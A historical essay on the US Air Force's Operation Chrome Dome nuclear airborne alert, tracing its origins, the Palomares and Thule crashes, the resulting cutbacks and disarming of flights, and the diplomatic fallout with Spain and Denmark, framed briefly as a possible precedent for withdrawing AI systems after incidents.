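# The End of Operation Chrome Dome after Palomares and Thule, and Its Use as a Precedent for AI

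## What Operation Chrome Dome was and why the bombers flew armed

From 1961 to 1968, under a United States Air Force programme called Operation Chrome Dome, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with thermonuclear bombs on board. SAC operated the country's nuclear bombers and land-based long-range missiles, and planners called the practice airborne alert. For most of those years about a dozen bombers were in the air at any moment, on routes from which they could turn towards targets in the Soviet Union. Two of them crashed abroad, in Spain in January 1966 and in Greenland in January 1968. SAC cut back the flights after the first crash and ordered the bombs off the aircraft the day after the second. Chrome Dome is therefore a possible precedent for other decisions to give up a dangerous practice, including the withdrawal of AI systems after incidents.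 Its value as a precedent depends partly on why the flights began.

### The case for keeping bombers in the air

In the 1950s most American nuclear striking power was based at airfields. RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, found that Soviet bombers, long-range missiles or both could destroy the force at its bases. Bombers would take hours to arrive, and the United States and Canada were building a line of radars across the Arctic to detect them. The line was virtually complete by 1960, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), but by then the Soviet Union had tested a missile that could cross the same distance in about half an hour.

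SAC's first answer was ground alert, in which armed bombers and their crews waited at the runway, ready to take off within about 15 minutes. General Thomas Power, who took over the command in July 1957, started it that October. According to the command's official history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991), 11 percent of SAC's bombers and tankers were on ground alert in the first year, a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

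Ground alert protects bombers only if a warning comes in time and commanders believe it. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from March 1958, the Air Force chief of staff conceded that future radars would pick up false targets. He proposed launching the alert bombers even on a doubtful warning because, unlike missiles, they could turn back. Airborne alert removed the need for a warning by keeping some bombers in flight. Those bombers would survive even a complete surprise and could retaliate, which Soviet planners would have to take into account. Power told Congress in February 1959 that "we must impress Mr. Khrushchev that we have" an airborne alert.

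Power saw other advantages too. Burr (2010), a historian of nuclear policy at the National Security Archive, writes that Power expected airborne alert to strengthen American diplomacy, and that a small standing operation could grow quickly in a crisis. Airborne alert also suited a plan to strike first, since the bombers would already be close to their targets, though the public case for it was based entirely on retaliation.

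The argument for the flights overstated the Soviet threat. In 1960 an Air Force intelligence briefing forecast 125 Soviet intercontinental missiles for 1961, 288 for 1962 and 490 for 1963. Burr gives the true numbers as 16, 56 and 122. SAC had about 100 bases, so the Soviet missiles of 1961 could not have hit even a fifth of them. Satellite photographs revealed the error that year, but Power disputed the correction. He argued in September 1961 that the usable photographs covered only a tenth of Soviet territory and could be missing many more launch pads. When the flights took the name Chrome Dome that autumn, the missile threat was real and growing, but much smaller than the one used to justify them.

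Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*, a 1961 article written with SAC's evident help, reported that Power meant to continue the flights until the country had a reliable missile-warning system, which people then expected around 1965. Lieutenant General Walter Sweeney, who commanded one of SAC's air forces, expected the flights to be permanent: "I think we'll never go back to not having it." Flying twelve aircraft cost $65 million a year in fuel and spare parts. Power wanted a quarter of the force in the air, which would cost an extra $750 million a year.

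### From the 1958 trial to twelve sorties a day

SAC tested the idea at Loring Air Force Base in Maine between September and December 1958, under the name Head Start. One B-52 took off every six hours and flew a loop over Canada and Greenland. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported the first results to the Secretary of Defense in *SAC Maneuver of Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958). He wrote that the aircraft had carried live bombs from 3 October, and that by the end of that month 108 of the 116 scheduled aircraft had flown without an accident, on missions of about 19 hours with one refuelling. Burr dates President Eisenhower's permission for the bombs to mid-October, but Twining's memorandum was written at the time and is probably more reliable.

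Air Force leaders were less impressed with the trial than SAC was. They sent back SAC's first report, and even the final version did not settle how day-long flights would affect the B-52s. A second trial in 1959 kept five bombers in the air at all times, and by early 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 such sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). On 18 January 1961 Washington let SAC announce the flights, on condition that it described them as "airborne indoctrination training". The label was partly true, since crews were practising for a much larger alert in which SAC would put a sixteenth or even an eighth of its bombers in the air. During 1961 SAC flew about twelve sorties a day in a series of operations code-named Cover All, Clear Road, Keen Axe and Wire Brush, each lasting a few weeks or months.

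Sources disagree about when Chrome Dome began, though armed bombers were flying well before either of the dates they give. In the Canadian government files in the University of Toronto's *Chrome Dome* collection, the operation of that name starts on 6 November 1961, the day after Wire Brush ended. Kristensen, in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, gives July 1961 and ties that date to an Air Force assurance to the Joint Chiefs that nothing barred nuclear-armed flights over Spain or Greenland. The July flights were called Keen Axe, so Kristensen is probably dating the full-scale programme, while the November date marks the new name and a new set of routes.

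Chrome Dome's new routes spread the bombers out. Earlier in 1961 they had flown "ladder" patterns up into the Canadian Arctic, which became so crowded that planners doubted they could safely add more aircraft. Under Chrome Dome, eight of the twelve daily sorties went north, most of them on a large circuit around Canada, and four crossed the Atlantic to the western Mediterranean. Two of the northern sorties flew the Thule monitor, a watch over the missile-warning radar in northern Greenland.

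A typical flight lasted 24 hours and covered some 11,000 miles, and for about 21 of those hours the bomber had enough fuel to reach its target. This was possible only because it refuelled in the air. KC-135 tankers from Spain, Alaska and the north-eastern United States met the bombers and flew a few metres from them while an operator on the tanker steered a rigid boom into the top of the bomber. A navigator on the northern route, writing in Air & Space Magazine's *A Hard Day's Night*, recalled the last refuelling near Mount McKinley in Alaska, 15 hours and nearly 7,000 miles into the flight, with nine hours left. Each flight refuelled more than once, so bombers carrying hydrogen bombs refuelled at least 24 times a day across the programme.

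Each bomber usually carried four B28 thermonuclear bombs, or two of a larger type such as the B53, according to Kristensen. With twelve aircraft up, 24 to 48 bombs were in the air at any moment. Under a system that SAC called positive control, crews stayed on their routes unless they received a coded order to attack. Time called the safeguards "damnfool-proof", but Major Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whom Burr cites, remembered no electronic lock that would have stopped a crew from arming and dropping the weapons, so SAC was relying on the crews' integrity.

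### How a bomb can scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion

In the early 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only when needed. Head Start was the first exercise with "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the core of plutonium or enriched uranium stays permanently inside. This made the bombs ready for immediate use, as an alert force required, but it also meant that every crash of an armed bomber involved a complete weapon.

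A shell of conventional high explosive surrounds the core. To produce a nuclear explosion, the detonators must set off the shell on all sides at almost the same instant, so that the blast squeezes the core evenly. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point. The uneven blast then breaks the core apart instead of compressing it, and scatters any plutonium in it as fragments and fine dust, which is dangerous mainly when inhaled. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if setting off its explosive at one point almost certainly produces no nuclear explosion. Such a weapon can still scatter plutonium. The idea of one-point safety was just taking hold in 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), and later became a requirement.

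Officials knew of the danger before the flights began. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1958 that a crash could spread plutonium well beyond the blast and force an evacuation and a clean-up. John McCone, also of the commission, wanted Head Start confined to Loring so that an accident on take-off or landing could contaminate only one base. One B-52 had caught fire there in June 1958, and another crashed nearby in early September. The Joint Chiefs focused on the worse outcome, an accidental nuclear explosion, and judged its likelihood a "negligible factor". Power called it "extremely remote" and wrote of balancing safety and quick reaction.

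A 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons, acknowledged that safety was a matter of "playing percentages", since bombs that had to be ready for use could never be absolutely safe. It warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could also provoke a public and diplomatic reaction strong enough to curtail the military's readiness. Time gave the public a simpler account in 1961: "At worst, only the TNT in an unarmed H-bomb explodes on impact" (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, 2011). This roughly matched what the experts believed about the risk of a nuclear explosion, but it didn't mention the plutonium.

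### Goldsboro and Yuba City

Two armed B-52s crashed in the first three months of 1961. Both were flying under Cover All, though later accounts often list them as Chrome Dome accidents.

In January, a bomber's right wing failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs on board. Lanyards pulled out the bombs' safety pins, and the arming sequence began. One bomb came down by parachute, almost intact, and a single switch still in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding. The other fell free and shattered. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts it needed to fire. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later said that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive notes that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. One-point safety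 would not have helped, because the danger was that the bomb would fire as designed.

The second crash, in March near Yuba City, California, began with a loss of cabin pressure. The crew descended to 10,000 feet, where the engines burn fuel faster, found they could no longer reach their tanker, and bailed out. Both bombs broke loose on impact, but neither exploded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

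The fixes that followed were to hardware. The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure after Goldsboro, and the Sandia investigators urged it to speed up a modification, already under way, that removed the lanyards from bombs of that family. Power had complained about the lanyards two years earlier, for operational reasons. The flights continued as before. SAC began its next run of twelve sorties a day on 1 April, within weeks of the Yuba City crash. It did redraw the routes in November, but because of congestion.

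### The Cuban missile crisis

SAC expanded the airborne alert to full scale only once. On 22 October 1962, when President Kennedy announced that Soviet missiles were in Cuba, Power ordered an eighth of the B-52 force into the air. SAC launched 66 bombers a day at first and 75 a day by 5 November. Most of the early increase went to the southern route because the base in Alaska could not refuel enough aircraft. On 24 October, SAC allowed crews to keep flying with one of their eight engines shut down. According to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, about 65 armed bombers were in the air at any time.

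By the time the expanded alert ended on 21 November, the bombers had flown 2,088 sorties and 41,168 hours without a significant accident. Kennedy went to SAC headquarters in December and presented Power with a plaque for the flight-safety record. The record covered only the airborne alert. Koser's *Strategic Air Command Casualties in the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that twelve people died in four other SAC operations during the crisis.

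The month understandably encouraged confidence. SAC had flown at about six times its normal rate, at short notice and with worn aircraft, and its procedures had worked. The daily "indoctrination" flights existed to rehearse this expansion. The month's flights also seem to have impressed Khrushchev, as intended. He later wrote that about 20 percent of SAC's aircraft had been kept aloft, when the true share of its bombers was under 5 percent.

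Flying 2,088 sorties without a crash is weak evidence of safety, because that is only about six months of ordinary flying. From November 1961 to January 1966, SAC flew roughly 20,000 sorties and lost two armed bombers, one in Maryland in 1964 on its way home from an alert flight and one in Spain in 1966. At that rate of about one crash per 10,000 sorties, the chance of flying 2,088 sorties without a crash is (1 − 1/10,000)^2,088, or about 81 percent. A clean record over that many sorties was therefore likely even for a programme that would lose an armed bomber every couple of years.

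## Palomares, 1966: the crash that cut back the flights

On 16 January 1966 a B-52 with the call sign Tea 16 left Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina carrying four B28 hydrogen bombs. It flew Chrome Dome's southern route and orbited near Turkey. On 17 January, on the way home, it met a KC-135 tanker near the Spanish coast for its third refuelling. The bomber came in slightly too fast, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the tanker's boom struck a longeron, one of the long beams that stiffen the fuselage. The left wing snapped off. Both aircraft crashed near Palomares, a village on the Mediterranean, and seven of the eleven men aboard them died.

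The collision happened during mid-air refuelling, which Chrome Dome crews had done at least 40,000 times since November 1961. The repairs that followed the 1961 crashes did not address the risk of a collision between two sound aircraft. SAC could train crews to approach more carefully, but bombers still had to fly within metres of a tanker to stay airborne for 24 hours.

### Three bombs on land and one in the sea

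Three of the bombs fell on land, one near the beach, one in a tomato field and one near a cemetery. The conventional explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over roughly two square kilometres, but there was no nuclear explosion.

More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. They removed 1,400 tons of what Strategic Air Command's official history called "slightly contaminated" soil and vegetation and shipped it to the United States. The Air Force tracked 26 people who might have had more serious exposure to plutonium. In 2001 it reviewed the sampling records and concluded that exposure had been minimal. Some plutonium remained at the site after the clean-up, and in October 2015 Spain and the United States signed a statement of intent to remove more contaminated soil.

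The fourth bomb had fallen into the sea. The Navy sent more than 30 ships and the research submersible Alvin to look for it. USS Petrel lifted it aboard on 7 April, after 80 days. The casing was dented and the tail slashed, but the arming switch was still on "safe". The crew had to pound on a jammed cover before they could make the warhead safe to transport.

The search was also a long public embarrassment. Washington's policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons abroad, which was hard to maintain while a fleet searched for one off a tourist coast. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, Air Force press officers were reduced to acknowledging that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing. When the Navy had the bomb on deck, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered the crew to tape over its serial number and markings. Spanish officials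 then inspected it while press photographers took pictures.

SAC's official history is oddly bland about the accident. It describes Tea 16's flight as "a training mission" and alert operations as running "without incident" up to that day, which leaves out Goldsboro, Yuba City and the Maryland crash of 1964. Palomares differed from those crashes in that it left plutonium in another country's fields.

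### Spain refuses the overflights

After the crash, Francisco Franco's government refused to let nuclear-armed bombers fly over Spain again because there might be another accident. It told the Americans that reinstating the flights was "out of the question" for the foreseeable future.

The Sandia study of 1959 had warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could provoke this kind of diplomatic reaction. The accident at Palomares provoked it despite being much smaller. Franco hosted American bases and, as a dictator, had little reason to fear voters, so his refusal is hard to attribute to pressure from an excitable public.

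In 1985 the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs asked a departmental historian, James Miller, whether the Palomares and Thule crashes held any lessons. In the foreword to his study, Colonel Michael Seaton treated overseas nuclear deployments as a "fact of life" and reported the view among officials that the damage from a future accident would depend largely on how well the two governments managed the emergency. Good management probably does help, but at Palomares the Americans recovered all four bombs, removed the soil they had agreed to remove and let Spanish officials see the last bomb, and Spain still refused the flights. The Spanish government was worried about another crash, which a competent cleanup would not make less likely.

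The refusal was a serious practical problem for SAC. Four of the twelve daily sorties had used the southern route, and some of the tankers that refueled them flew from Spanish bases. The tankers carried no bombs, so a ban on nuclear overflights did not ground them. But bombers that could not cross Spain had to enter the western Mediterranean through the narrow Strait of Gibraltar, or over France or North Africa. France was an unpromising alternative because it was pulling out of NATO's integrated command that year.

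Even so, the ban explains only part of the reduction. If SAC had given up the southern route and changed nothing else, it would still have flown eight sorties a day, but it ended up flying about four. At least half of the reduction therefore came from the northern flights. Spain had no say over those, so the reasons for cutting them have to be found in Washington.

### What the Pentagon was arguing about

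Senior Defense Department officials had been trying to end airborne alert for several years before Tea 16 crashed, according to Unredacted. *SAC Airborne Alert Indoctrination Program* (1965), a top-secret set of Joint Chiefs of Staff papers, includes a memorandum on the programme from their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, to McNamara, dated 9 December 1965, less than six weeks before the crash.

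At the time, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs were also fighting over the bomber force as a whole. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968* (Poole, 2012), mostly covers fleet sizes, missiles and ground alert. It is still the best guide to how each side would have viewed keeping a dozen bombers in the air, because the same beliefs applied to both questions.

McNamara judged nuclear forces by a standard he called assured destruction, which he defined in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society "even after a surprise attack". Airborne alert had been invented to meet the danger of surprise attack, but by the mid-1960s the United States had other weapons that could survive one. SAC had 26 intercontinental missiles on alert at the end of 1961, the first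 winter of Chrome Dome, and 829 at the end of 1965. Most of the 829 were Minutemen in hardened underground silos, which could launch almost at once and cost much less to operate than bombers. The Navy's missile submarines added several hundred more missiles. McNamara's analysts calculated that a fraction of the planned force would be enough for assured destruction.

By that reasoning, the twelve bombers in the air contributed almost nothing. They made up about 1 percent of SAC's bombers and land-based missiles on alert, and they were the only part of the alert force whose daily operations made a crash likely sooner or later.

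The Joint Chiefs thought this way of counting was too confident. They wanted to plan around what the Soviet Union could do rather than estimates of what it intended to do. Between January 1964 and the spring of 1966, the number of Soviet missiles in hardened silos grew from 25 to 229. In December 1966, Wheeler told President Johnson that deterrence was a matter of technology and also "a state of mind", a view close to General Power's earlier argument that Khrushchev had to be impressed.

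They also had a good technical point, because missiles were new and nobody had fired them in a war. SAC's commander reported in the spring of 1966 that missile reliability had risen to 64 percent, from 35 percent in January 1964. McNamara himself accepted that bombers were a hedge in case missiles performed unexpectedly badly, but he meant the bomber fleet as a whole, and SAC had 314 bombers on alert at the end of 1965. If 64 percent of the 829 missiles worked, SAC would still have about 530, compared with 24 to 48 bombs on the twelve aircraft in the air. Those twelve would be needed only if an attack destroyed the bombers on the ground without warning and most of the missiles also proved useless. This was possible, but it had become a much narrower case than the one Power had made in 1959.

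Cost and the Vietnam War were also reasons to cut back the flights. SAC's bombers had been flying combat missions in Southeast Asia since June 1965, which took aircraft, crews and mechanics away from nuclear duty. SAC was also retiring its older B-47s, and its bomber fleet shrank from 807 aircraft to 674 during 1966. All this made it harder, even for officers who believed in the flights, to commit twelve B-52s and their tankers to them every day.

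The clearest dispute between McNamara and the Chiefs in 1966 was over ground alert. In July McNamara proposed cutting the share of bombers kept ready at the runway from 53 percent to 43 percent, with fewer crews per aircraft. He expected these cuts, together with some changes to how the bombers were based, to save $100–200 million in the first year and about $1 billion over five years. The Chiefs asked him to keep the old alert rate and crew numbers. Poole records that he refused both requests and that his only concession was to keep some old Titan missiles.

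### From twelve sorties to about four

Histories usually give the cut in airborne alert as twelve sorties a day to four, and SAC's own figures support this. The official history includes a count of the B-52s in the air on the last day of each year:

| 31 December | B-52s on airborne alert |
| --- | --- |
| 1962 | 12 |
| 1963 | 11 |
| 1964 | 9 |
| 1965 | 12 |
| 1966 | 3 |
| 1967 | 4 |

Each count covers a single day, so small differences mean little. In 1964, for example, the count was nine, although the programme was nominally flying twelve sorties a day that year too. But the drop between 1965 and 1966 is far too large for the choice of day to explain.

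The cut to four aircraft almost certainly came after the crash, at some point in 1966. SAC's count in the table is still twelve on 31 December 1965, only 17 days before the crash. That makes it very unlikely that the programme was already down to four by then, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The magazine attributes the cut to the growing Minuteman force and better warning, and it may well be right about those motives, since the missiles and warning radars were in place before the crash. The crash probably settled a long-running argument about the flights.

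It is less clear why the flights were cut back rather than stopped. McNamara had shown over ground alert that he was willing to overrule the Chiefs on readiness, so their opposition alone explains little. I think two features of the programme itself mattered more, though this is an inference.

Chrome Dome's official purpose was training, which could continue at a third of the size. The Thule monitor was a round-the-clock watch, which SAC could not reduce without leaving gaps.

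The number of sorties was also easy to compromise on. The two sides had reached a similar compromise in December 1965, when McNamara's office let SAC keep 555 B-52s until mid-1967 after he had proposed 465. Keeping four flights a day let the Chiefs expand the programme again in a crisis and gave its critics most of the savings. At the 1961 cost of $65 million a year for twelve aircraft, dropping eight would have saved about $43 million a year.

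The training argument was weakened by the fact that crews do not need live hydrogen bombs to practise a route or a refuelling. The 1958 trial at Loring had begun without live bombs. Four bombers also offered little guarantee of retaliation, since they carried only 8 to 16 bombs between them.

Cutting the flights from twelve a day to four made a crash less likely, roughly in proportion to the number of flights. The earlier rate was about one lost bomber per 10,000 sorties, though this estimate rests on only two crashes. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one armed bomber in any two years was 58 percent with twelve sorties a day and about 25 percent with four. Each remaining flight was as dangerous as before, and the northern routes still crossed other countries' territory.

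## Thule, 1968: the crash that ended the armed flights

The next crash happened on one of the northern flights that SAC had kept. On 21 January 1968, two years and four days after Palomares, a B-52 with the call sign Hobo 28 left Plattsburgh Air Force Base in New York to fly the Thule monitor mission, which kept watch over the warning radar in Greenland. The plane carried seven men and four B28 hydrogen bombs.

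### A fire in the cabin

Before take-off the spare pilot, Major Alfred D'Amario, put three foam cushions on a heating vent under a seat on the lower deck. Some hours into the flight the crew were cold even with the heater turned up, so D'Amario opened a valve to draw in more hot air from the engines. The heater was faulty, so the air reached the cabin with hardly any cooling. Within half an hour the cabin was uncomfortably hot and the cushions had caught fire.

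The navigator searched the lower deck twice before he found the fire, and two extinguishers failed to put it out. At 3.22 p.m. Eastern time, about 90 miles south of Thule, the captain, John Haug, radioed the base to report the fire and ask to land. Within five minutes the electrical power had failed and the pilots could not read their instruments through the smoke. The crew waited to eject until D'Amario saw the lights of the base directly below. Six men ejected and survived. The co-pilot, Leonard Svitenko, had given D'Amario his ejection seat to take a rest period, and he died trying to get out through a lower hatch.

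The empty bomber flew on, turned round and hit the sea ice at 3.39, about 7.5 miles west of the base. It still had almost a full load of fuel, according to Taschner, in *Nuclear Weapon Accident Near Thule Air Base, Greenland*. The conventional explosive in all four bombs detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. The blasts and the burning fuel left a black patch on the ice, 720 yards long and 155 yards wide, which held much of the scattered plutonium.

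Of the nuclear weapon accidents in the Department of Defense's summaries, only Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely. Their causes had almost nothing in common. Hobo 28 had met its tanker without trouble, so better refuelling would not have prevented the crash at Thule.

### The clean-up and the story of the missing bomb

Denmark, which governed Greenland, wanted the Americans to remove all the wreckage and the contaminated ice. The Americans preferred to leave the wreckage in place, according to Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026), but they gave way, probably because the future of the base was at stake. They had to finish before the ice melted in summer and the debris fell into the bay.

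The crews worked in darkness until mid-February, at temperatures that fell to about −60 °C. They scraped up the black snow with road graders and sealed it in tanks for shipment to South Carolina. The Americans had a new plutonium detector, which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had developed after the Palomares crash. The general in charge, Richard Hunziker, estimated that his teams removed 93 percent of the contaminated material. Danish workers later blamed illnesses on the clean-up. Studies found more cancer among them than in comparison groups but could not attribute it to radiation, and in 1995 the Danish government paid 1,700 workers 50,000 kroner each.

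The story that one whole bomb still lies under the ice is almost certainly wrong. It has circulated since 1987, the BBC revived it in 2008, and it still appears in the title of Domeneghetti's *When America lost a nuclear bomb in Greenland*. After the BBC's reports, the Danish foreign minister asked for an inquiry, and Christensen (2009), in *The Marshal's Baton*, examined 348 American documents on the fate of the weapons.

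The confusion over whether a bomb was lost is mostly about the secondary, the part of a hydrogen bomb that supplies most of its energy and is set off by a small fission bomb called the primary. The clean-up teams recovered pieces of secondaries equal to 94 percent of the weight of three, and American analysts could not identify any piece as coming from the fourth. Many of the pieces were small, unnumbered and widely scattered. As Christensen argues, the teams are much more likely to have found about 70 percent of all four secondaries than nearly all of three and nothing of the fourth.

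Christensen also compares the official estimate of the plutonium scattered on the ice, about 6 kilograms, with the roughly 7.5 kilograms he calculates for the four bombs. I find this less convincing than he does, because three bombs would have held about 5.6 kilograms, which fits the official estimate just as well. The debris is better evidence. Within six days SAC's team had located the parachute packs of all four weapons and three of the four tritium reservoirs, which sit inside the warhead, and searchers later recovered the fourth reservoir.

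In August 1968 the Americans sent a small submersible, Star III, to search the seabed. Engineers at Sandia had calculated how a single component, a cylinder with rounded ends, would have drifted as it sank. Christensen concludes that this was the uranium core of one secondary, perhaps half a metre long, which he nicknames the marshal's baton. Star III did not find it, so this weapon part may still be there, if it survived the crash.

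### How the Thule monitor could have caused a false alarm

The radar at Thule was one of three stations in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). If it went silent, SAC would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a line had failed. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC headquarters lost contact with all three stations at once on 24 November 1961. The cause was a fault at a relay station in Colorado, and the crew of a B-52 flying near Thule confirmed that nobody had attacked the base. Keeping a bomber near Thule at all times was a sensible response to that kind of failure.

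The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that this safeguard could itself have produced a false sign of attack. SAC had three main indications of what was happening at Thule: the radar's own signal, radio contact with the bomber, and a "bomb alarm", a set of sensors that reported the flash of a nuclear explosion. The following combinations were possible:

| Event | Radar signal | Contact with bomber | Bomb alarm | What it would look like |
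| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A communications line fails | Lost | Working | No flash | A fault, which the crew can confirm |
| The bomber crashes away from the base | Working | Lost | No flash | An aircraft accident |
| The bomber crashes into the radar | Lost | Lost | No flash | An accident or a non-nuclear attack |
| A bomb causes a nuclear explosion at the base | Lost | Lost | Flash, or lost | A nuclear attack |

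The actual crash was the second case. Sagan's main concern was the third, in which one accident destroys both the radar and the aircraft assigned to monitor it. A surprise attack with conventional weapons, meant to blind the United States before a larger strike, would have looked the same. SAC's remaining source of information would have been an undersea cable known to be unreliable. The United States did not add a satellite link until 1974.

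Wentworth reports that a friend who worked in the building where this cable came ashore watched the crash and remembered the bomber narrowly missing the building. "Narrowly" is doubtful, because the bomber came down 7.5 miles from the base, but the empty aircraft had been directly over the base a few minutes earlier.

The fourth case was much less likely, because the bombs' designers had tried to make an accidental nuclear explosion almost impossible. The crashes offer little proof that they had succeeded, so confidence in the bombs had to come from their design and testing. The conventional explosive had gone off in six bombs, two at Palomares and four at Thule. Even if each of those blasts had carried a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 53 percent chance that none of the six caused one.

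There are good replies to Sagan. Haug reported the fire 17 minutes before impact, so Thule had time to warn SAC that its bomber was in trouble. The other two radar stations would have kept working and detected no missiles in the areas they covered. If SAC had still feared an attack, its natural first step would have been to launch the bombers on ground alert, which could turn back. A false alarm at Thule would therefore have been several steps away from nuclear war.

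But these replies don't address the design flaw. The monitor was useful only if the bomber and the radar were unlikely to fail together, yet SAC had the bomber circle close to the radar with a heavy load of fuel and four bombs. An unarmed aircraft flying further away could have done the same job with less danger. Few people outside SAC could have pointed this out. According to Sagan, SAC had kept the assignment from civilian officials in Washington because it judged they had no "need to know".

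### The order of 22 January

The day after the crash, SAC's airborne alert aircraft were ordered to fly without nuclear weapons. It is not entirely clear who gave the order. Kristensen attributes it to the Pentagon in one passage of *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* and to SAC in another. Both could be right if leaders in Washington made the decision and SAC issued the order. Collison (2016) quotes a memo in which Brigadier General Marshall Garth wrote that SAC had "terminated the carrying of nuclear weapons aboard airborne alert aircraft". None of these accounts names the person who signed the order.

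Garth's wording covers only the weapons on one class of flights, not the flights themselves or the armed bombers waiting at runways. Collison adds that SAC stopped carrying nuclear weapons on all its bombers a week later. If this refers to the whole force, it is wrong, because armed aircraft remained on ground alert for another 23 years.

On 24 January, Torben Rønne, the Danish ambassador in Washington, told John Leddy, the State Department's head of European affairs, that people at Thule were still seeing B-52s, and asked whether they carried hydrogen bombs. SAC had ordered the bombs off the planes two days before, but Leddy promised only to check with the Defense Department, according to *Greenland Overflights* (Klebenov, 1968). He also couldn't say whether Hobo 28 had been on a surveillance mission. Even if someone had meant the order as a gesture to Denmark, Leddy had not been told, though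 he was the official dealing with the Danes.

### Denmark's nuclear ban

Denmark had refused since 1957 to have nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish general election. The American ambassador, Katherine White, warned Washington on 22 January that the repercussions could be severe. Within hours the Danish foreign minister said publicly that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that he assumed American bombers did not carry them overhead. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag went further and said there "can be no overflights over Greenland by aircraft carrying nuclear weapons".

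In fact, there had been such flights every day for years. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule and was not on a routine flight there. The bomber did divert to the base in its last 17 minutes, when Haug was trying to make an emergency landing, but the story was badly misleading because the bomber's assignment was to circle nearby. Both governments adopted the story, and it held until declassified documents contradicted it in the 1990s.

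American officials had some reason to think they had permission. A 1951 defence agreement gave them wide freedom in Greenland and did not mention nuclear weapons. In 1957 the American ambassador sounded out H. C. Hansen, then the Danish prime minister, about storing nuclear weapons at Thule. Hansen replied in a secret letter that the ambassador had not raised any specific plan for "supplies of munition of a special kind", and that he had no further comment. The Americans took this as consent. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* documents, published in June 2025, include a State Department view that the United States could do "almost anything, literally, that we want to in Greenland".

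The United States kept four bombs at Thule for about eight months in 1958 and stored nuclear weapons there again from December 1959 until 1965. Klebenov's *U.S. Air Force Routes* records that Leddy told Rønne the Danish leaders' statements "had come as a surprise to us". Given this history, he was probably sincere. Hansen's arrangement depended on nobody asking openly about American nuclear weapons in Greenland, as many Danes were doing after the crash.

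A second set of documents, the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025), covers the crisis that followed. On 8 February the Danish parliament resolved that the government should seek absolute guarantees that Greenland would be free of nuclear weapons, on the ground and in the air. Five days later David McKillop, who ran the State Department's Scandinavian desk, warned his superiors that the Danes "do hold the strongest cards". He feared that an inflexible answer would lead Denmark to question the whole 1951 agreement (McKillop, *Talking Points*, 1968). This mattered so much because of the radar, which American officials expected to need until at least the early 1970s. Their firm policy was to keep the argument over bombs from endangering it.

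McKillop proposed a confidential assurance that the United States would not store nuclear weapons in Greenland or fly them over it unless both governments agreed that a threat required it. American officials would add orally that an extreme emergency might leave no time to consult. He also drafted a sentence for the Danish government to use in public, which said that American activities in Greenland "are and will continue to be" in accord with Danish nuclear policy but made no claim about the past.

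The Danes wanted more than reassurance, and pointed out in a diplomatic note to the State Department (1968) that their nuclear policy was inconsistent with the 1951 agreement. After four months of negotiation, the two governments reached a new agreement that applied the Danish policy to Greenland. The United States could concede this much more easily than a year earlier, because it had removed its nuclear bombs from Thule in 1965 and its airborne alert aircraft no longer carried any.

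The full history came out only in 1995. In June the Danish government confirmed the overflights in a report to parliament, and Hansen's letter became public. The government still maintained that there had been no nuclear weapons on the ground. In July the United States told Copenhagen in a letter that there had been, as the Nuclear Information Project's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland* describes.

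### Armed bombers after January 1968

SAC kept flying airborne alert missions, but without bombs. By April 1968 it had moved the monitoring flights from Thule to Alaska, according to Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025). The flights may have returned to Thule later, since Kristensen describes a Thule monitor mission in December 1969 that stayed outside Greenland's airspace. That mission was unarmed, which suggests that the bombs had never been necessary for monitoring the radar.

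Bombers stayed on ground alert with nuclear weapons on board until President George H. W. Bush ended the practice in 1991. Ground alert avoided the risks of refuelling and day-long flights, but the 1968 order did nothing about the risk of fire on the ground. On 15 September 1980 an engine caught fire on an armed B-52 at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and burned for about three hours. A strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. If it had blown the other way, the fire could have spread plutonium, as at Palomares and Thule.

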